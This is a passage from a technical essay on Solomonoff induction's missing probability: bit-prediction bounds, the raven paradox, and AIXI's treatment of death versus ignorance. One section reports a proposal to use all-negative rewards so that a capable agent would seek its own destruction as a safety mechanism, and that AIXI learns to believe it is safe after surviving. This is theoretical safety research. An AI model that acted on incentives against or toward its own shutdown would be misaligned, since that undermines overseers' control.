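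Another remedy would be to delete every program that prints only finitely many symbols. In the example, only "ones for ever" would remain, and after two ones the prior would give a third one a probability of 1. The normalised prior gives a zero a probability of 1/3, although the program that prints that zero prints nothing afterwards. But deletion requires knowing which programs print for ever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* describes a reference machine for which the resulting prior is not even limit computable. On that machine, program number n prints for ever only if n belongs to a certain set, and anyone who knew the prior's values for two short strings could tell whether n belongs. Leike and Hutter choose a set for which no program's guesses about membership always settle on the right answer.

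### Rules that fix only some of the bits

On a computable sequence, the missing probability is part of M's error, so its sum is also at most Km · ln 2. This bound does not apply if only part of the sequence follows a rule. Suppose every bit in an even position repeats the bit before it, as in 00 11 00 00 11, while the bits in odd positions are arbitrary. Anyone can learn to predict the repeated bits, but the sequence need not be computable.

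Classification has the same structure. A sequence might consist of films, each followed by a bit indicating whether the film is in colour. A short program can calculate this bit from the film, but any realistic distribution over films is very complicated. Hutter asked whether M would learn such partial rules, and the question stayed open for six years.

Suppose a program reads the bits of a sequence so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that if the program makes infinitely many predictions on the sequence and all of them are correct, the normalised prior's probability for the predicted bits tends to 1.

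The proof starts with strings x that obey the rule in every bit except the last. No such string is the beginning of another, so the argument about breaks in a run of ones applies, and M(x) is at most a constant times m(x), the probability that a program prints exactly x and halts. Correcting the last bit of x gives a string y, and m(y) differs from m(x) by at most a constant factor. The ratio of the wrong bit's probability to the right bit's is therefore at most a constant times m(y)/M(y). That bound tends to zero along any infinite sequence, so the wrong bit's probability does too.

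The last step relied on an unpublished result that Lattimore and colleagues knew from private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public version. They give a different proof, which also gives some information about the speed of convergence. If a program of k bits decides which strings obey the rule, the squared errors on the bits that the rule fixes total at most a constant times k⁴ · 2^(2k). For k = 100, this bound is about 10^68 times that constant.

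The sum of the unsquared errors can be unbounded. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for one computable rule there are arbitrarily long strings on which the errors add up to at least the order of log N / (log log N)², where N is the length. This happens even in classification when every label is zero, if the inputs are chosen badly enough. The expression grows extremely slowly, and with base-2 logarithms it is only about 10 for N = 2^1000.

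The proofs use a game similar to the one between User and Server. Alice distributes a total weight of at most 1 over strings, a little at a time. Bob divides a unit of probability among the branches of the tree of strings and tries to keep the probability high wherever Alice has placed weight. He can't take back probability he has assigned, so she can add weight on branches where he has put little. Alice's weights correspond to M's probabilities for wrong bits, and the sum of the ratios of her weight to his probability along a branch corresponds to the total error.

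Classification is easier than the general case. For classifiers that run within a fixed computable time limit, the bound on the squared errors is of the order of k³ · (log k)⁴, or about 2·10^9 for k = 100, ignoring a constant factor that depends on the time limit. It works even better to give the prior the inputs separately, as AIXI receives its actions, so that the prior doesn't have to predict them. The sum of the unsquared errors then stays below a constant.

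### Where the unnormalised prior fails

Lattimore and colleagues also constructed a sequence of repeated bits on which M's probability for the repeated bit does not tend to 1. The construction begins with a finite string z after which M assigns almost no probability to either next bit. To find z, they choose a number n, start with the empty string, and follow the rising estimates of M. Whenever the estimate for z followed by some bit exceeds 2^(−n), they append the opposite bit to z.

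Every extension uses up at least 2^(−n) of the available probability, so there are fewer than 2^n extensions. After the last one, M(z0) and M(z1) are each at most 2^(−n). But a program can carry out this procedure and print z as it goes. The only information it needs is n, so M(z) is at least 2^(−K(n)) up to a constant factor. After printing z, the program waits forever for an estimate to rise high enough to trigger another extension.

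For n = 100, the two continuations have a combined probability of at most 2^(−99). The usual upper bound on K(100) is about 12 bits, so M(z) is at least about 2^(−12), leaving aside the constants. The two continuations therefore account for less than 2^(−86) of M(z), and the rest is missing.

Joining such strings together, with a larger n each time, gives an infinite sequence ω. The earlier blocks can change M's predictions in the next block by at most a factor that depends on those earlier blocks, and a large enough n outweighs this factor. Along ω, the sum of the probabilities M gives to 0 and 1 as the next bit comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often.

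The last step is to write each bit of ω twice. Any program that prints the first few bits of ω and then stops can be changed to print each bit twice and stop just before repeating the last one, using only a fixed number of extra bits. At infinitely many of these stopping points, the missing probability therefore stays above a positive constant, so M's probability for the repeated bit stays below some number less than 1.

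Despite this failure, someone who always picks the more probable bit under M will eventually guess every repeated bit correctly. M's probability for the repeated bit never falls below a positive constant, and its probability for the wrong bit tends to zero because it is no higher than under the normalised prior. If fair coin tosses determine the odd bits, the source is computable and M converges with probability 1, so such a sequence would practically never arise by chance.

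The failure may also depend on the version of M. Lattimore and colleagues define M through a universal machine. Bauwens and Kuznetsov allow any semimeasure that a program can approximate from below and that dominates all others that can be approximated this way, and they think the failure occurs for some of these semimeasures but not all.

### Black ravens that lower belief

Missing probability can also affect belief in a general law. According to Nicod's criterion, observing an F that is a G increases our belief that all Fs are Gs, so a black raven should support the hypothesis that all ravens are black. This leads to a well-known paradox. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a green apple should also support the hypothesis about ravens.

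*Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the universal prior violates the principle that observing a black raven supports the hypothesis that all ravens are black. Each observation is one of four symbols, which stand for a black raven, a non-black raven, a black non-raven and a non-black non-raven. The belief that all ravens are black is the total weight of the programs that fit the data and never print the symbol for a non-black raven.

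Their first example needs no missing probability. On a specially designed machine, three hypotheses have nearly all the weight:

- Only objects that are neither black nor ravens will ever appear (1/2).
- Only black ravens will ever appear (1/4).
- One black raven will appear, followed by non-black ravens for ever (slightly under 1/4).

The first two hypotheses are compatible with the law, so the initial belief in it is about 75%. A black raven refutes the first hypothesis and leaves the other two with about equal weight, so belief in the law falls to about 50%.

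To find out when this happens on an arbitrary machine, Leike and Hutter sort the programs consistent with the data so far into five groups, whose total weights they call A to E.

| Group | Next symbol | Ever prints a non-black raven? |
|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | no |
| B | wrong | yes |
| C | right | no |
| D | right | yes |
| E | none | no |

Before the observation, the odds in favour of the law are A + C + E to B + D. Afterwards they are C to D. Belief in the law therefore falls exactly when D · (A + E) is greater than B · C.

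On a computable sequence without non-black ravens, such as an endless series of black ravens, A and B both equal 2^(−K(t)) at step t, up to a constant factor. C stays above a positive constant, and D tends to zero. Without group E, B · C would exceed D · A from some step on, and every observation after that would increase the belief. E also tends to zero, but it can be far larger than A and B.

A program can contain a short description of a number n, print the first n symbols of the sequence, and then continue one symbol at a time. Before printing symbol t, it searches for a description of t that is shorter than log₂ t bits. Most numbers have no such description, so the program soon reaches a t for which the search never ends, and it stops printing. It needs only about K(n) bits to describe n, whereas a program that printed a wrong symbol at that t would need at least about log₂ t bits.

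Suppose that n is 2^1024 and its description takes 20 bits. Leaving aside constants, E is then at least 2^(−20). D is also at least 2^(−20), because a non-black raven could still appear after exactly 4n symbols, and 4n also has a short description. The product D · E is therefore at least 2^(−40), while B · C is at most about 2^(−1024), so the next black raven lowers the belief in the law. If D and E are close to these minimums, the drop is only about one part in 10^12, up to constants.

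The programs in group E count in favour of the law only because they stop before printing a non-black raven. When another symbol arrives, they no longer count in its favour, and this happens infinitely often on every computable sequence without non-black ravens. Under the normalised prior, group E contributes nothing, and belief in the law falls at most finitely many times on such a sequence.

Even under the normalised prior, the belief that all ravens are black can fall infinitely often on sequences that no program can compute. After a long series of green apples, almost all the weight is on programs that continue with green apples and so satisfy the law. A black raven at a suitable moment rules these out and leaves only programs in which the pattern breaks. A fixed fraction of the remaining weight belongs to programs that go on to print a non-black raven, since this takes only a few extra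 bits, so the belief falls. Repeating the surprise after ever longer series of apples produces infinitely many drops. For random sequences, whether the belief falls infinitely often may depend on the reference machine or on the particular data.

### Why Leike and Hutter reject the criterion

Leike and Hutter think Nicod's criterion is at fault, and they repeat a counterexample by the statistician I. J. Good. One possible world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird drawn at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, so if both worlds were equally probable beforehand, drawing a black raven lowers the probability that all ravens are black from 50% to 9%. They also imagine a friend who collects atypical objects. A black raven in her collection is hardly evidence that ravens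 are usually black.

Both examples depend on background knowledge. According to *On Nicod's Condition, Rules of Induction and the Raven Paradox* (2013), the philosopher Carl Hempel, who formulated the paradox, believed that one should judge the criterion without background knowledge. The same paper argues that suitable background knowledge can refute any rule of induction, so Good's example may not count against this criterion in particular. The result for M is a more direct reply to Hempel, because it holds on every reference machine and requires no assumptions about ravens. However, M's infinitely many violations of the criterion on computable sequences come from programs that stop printing, and normalising M leaves only finitely many violations.

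### Missing probability as death

An agent needs a percept before it can choose its next action, so if no percept comes, it never acts again. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) therefore interpret the missing probability after an action as the agent's estimate of the chance that the action will kill it.

AIXI multiplies each future reward by the probability of the percepts that lead to it, so missing probability adds nothing to the total. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI, which has no separate concept of death, behaves exactly as if death were a state whose reward is always zero.

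Adding the same constant to all rewards can reverse an agent's choices here, because the value of death stays at zero. Normally it would leave them unchanged. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives an example with two levers. The careful lever always gives a reward of 1. The risky lever gives 2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise the interaction ends. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t), and the agent knows all of this.

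Always pulling the careful lever is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The agent receives the risky lever's reward at step t only if it survives t pulls, so always pulling that lever is worth 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, and the agent chooses the careful lever. If both rewards are reduced by 1, the careful lever is worth 0 and the risky one 1/3, so the agent chooses the risky lever. If the careful lever gives r and the risky one r + 1, the agent chooses the careful lever when r is above 1/2 and the risky one when r is below 1/2.

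Martin and colleagues prove the two extreme cases for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards cannot be negative and some action has a positive value, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety mechanism, since the agent would try to destroy itself once it became capable enough. But they warn that such an agent would be dangerous, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge.

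### What the agent learns from surviving

AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate its risk of death. In any computable environment, its estimate for the actions it takes tends to zero, whether or not the environment is dangerous.

For every dangerous environment there is a safe one that gives the same relative probabilities to all percepts but never ends. Each time the agent survives a risky step, the safe hypothesis gains weight relative to the dangerous one. The agent can never observe evidence that shifts weight back to the dangerous hypothesis, because only its own death would provide that evidence.

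Suppose the true risk is 1% per step, and the agent initially gives the dangerous hypothesis 1,000 times the weight of the safe one. Each survived step multiplies this ratio by 0.99, so the safe hypothesis has the greater weight after 688 steps. The probability of surviving that long is 0.99^688, or about one in 1,000. Most such agents die while they still give the dangerous hypothesis more weight, and only the few that survive longer become convinced that they are safe. The limit applies only to histories that go on forever, which have probability zero if the risk stays at 1%.

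The result does not extend to actions the agent avoids. Martin and colleagues describe an environment with one safe action and another that is like jumping off a cliff. If rewards are positive, AIXI never jumps, so it never finds out whether the danger is real, as with the trap lever. It can become certain that it will survive if it continues as before, and still believe that jumping would kill it.

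### Missing probability as ignorance

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes the possibility of an ending literally, treating a semimeasure as a description of a random output that may be finite or infinite. But some of the missing probability has nothing to do with danger. The program that searches for a short description of t produces no more output once it reaches a t that has none, because the search never ends. This happens whatever the agent's situation is.

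In *Value Under Ignorance*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter write that they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match the chance of death. They suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next. A semimeasure then represents the set of all probability distributions obtained by dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations. In the machine with three programs, the probability of another 1 after 11 could be anything from 1/2 to 3/4, because any share of the missing 1/4 could belong to 1.

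The agent needs a rule for making decisions with such a set. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. Suppose one ticket pays 1 if the next symbol is a one and another pays 1 if it is a zero. The tickets are worth 1/2 and 1/4 separately but 1 together, because one of them must pay if a symbol comes. Under the death reading, the pair is worth only 3/4, because neither ticket pays if the sequence ends.

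In the lever example, the worst continuation after an ending is the lowest possible reward at every later step. The table compares the value of always pulling the risky lever under the two readings and under normalisation, which leaves out the possibility of an ending.

| Careful reward, risky reward | Value of careful lever | Risky lever, death | Risky lever, ignorance | Risky lever, normalised |
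|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| −2, −1 | −2 | −0.33 | −1.67 | −1 |

The careful lever is better only under the death reading, and only in the first row. Under the other two readings, adding a constant to all rewards raises the value of both levers by that constant, so the choice stays the same.

The second row follows from a general theorem. When rewards are never negative and can be zero, the Choquet integral gives the same value as AIXI's usual formula, because the worst that can follow an ending is a reward of zero forever, which is also what the death reading assumes. An AIXI with rewards from 0 to 1 therefore behaves the same whether its missing probability stands for death or for ignorance combined with pessimism.

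The ignorance reading has a technical advantage for other utilities. If the utility is continuous and never negative, and a program can approximate it from below, then a program can also approximate the Choquet value from below, including the value of the best policy. Under the death reading, this generally fails when some rewards are negative. This advantage is limited because the known method of approximating AIXI requires only that the values be limit computable. However, the death reading can give an ending any utility, even one lower than that of every possible continuation, which the Choquet integral can't do.

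Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, and they suggest looking for a philosophically justified way to normalise instead. Normalising would suit an agent whose interaction never ends. But if the risky lever does end half of all interactions, an agent that normalises expects a value of 2 from that lever in the first row and gets 2/3 on average, less than the 1 it would have got from the careful lever.
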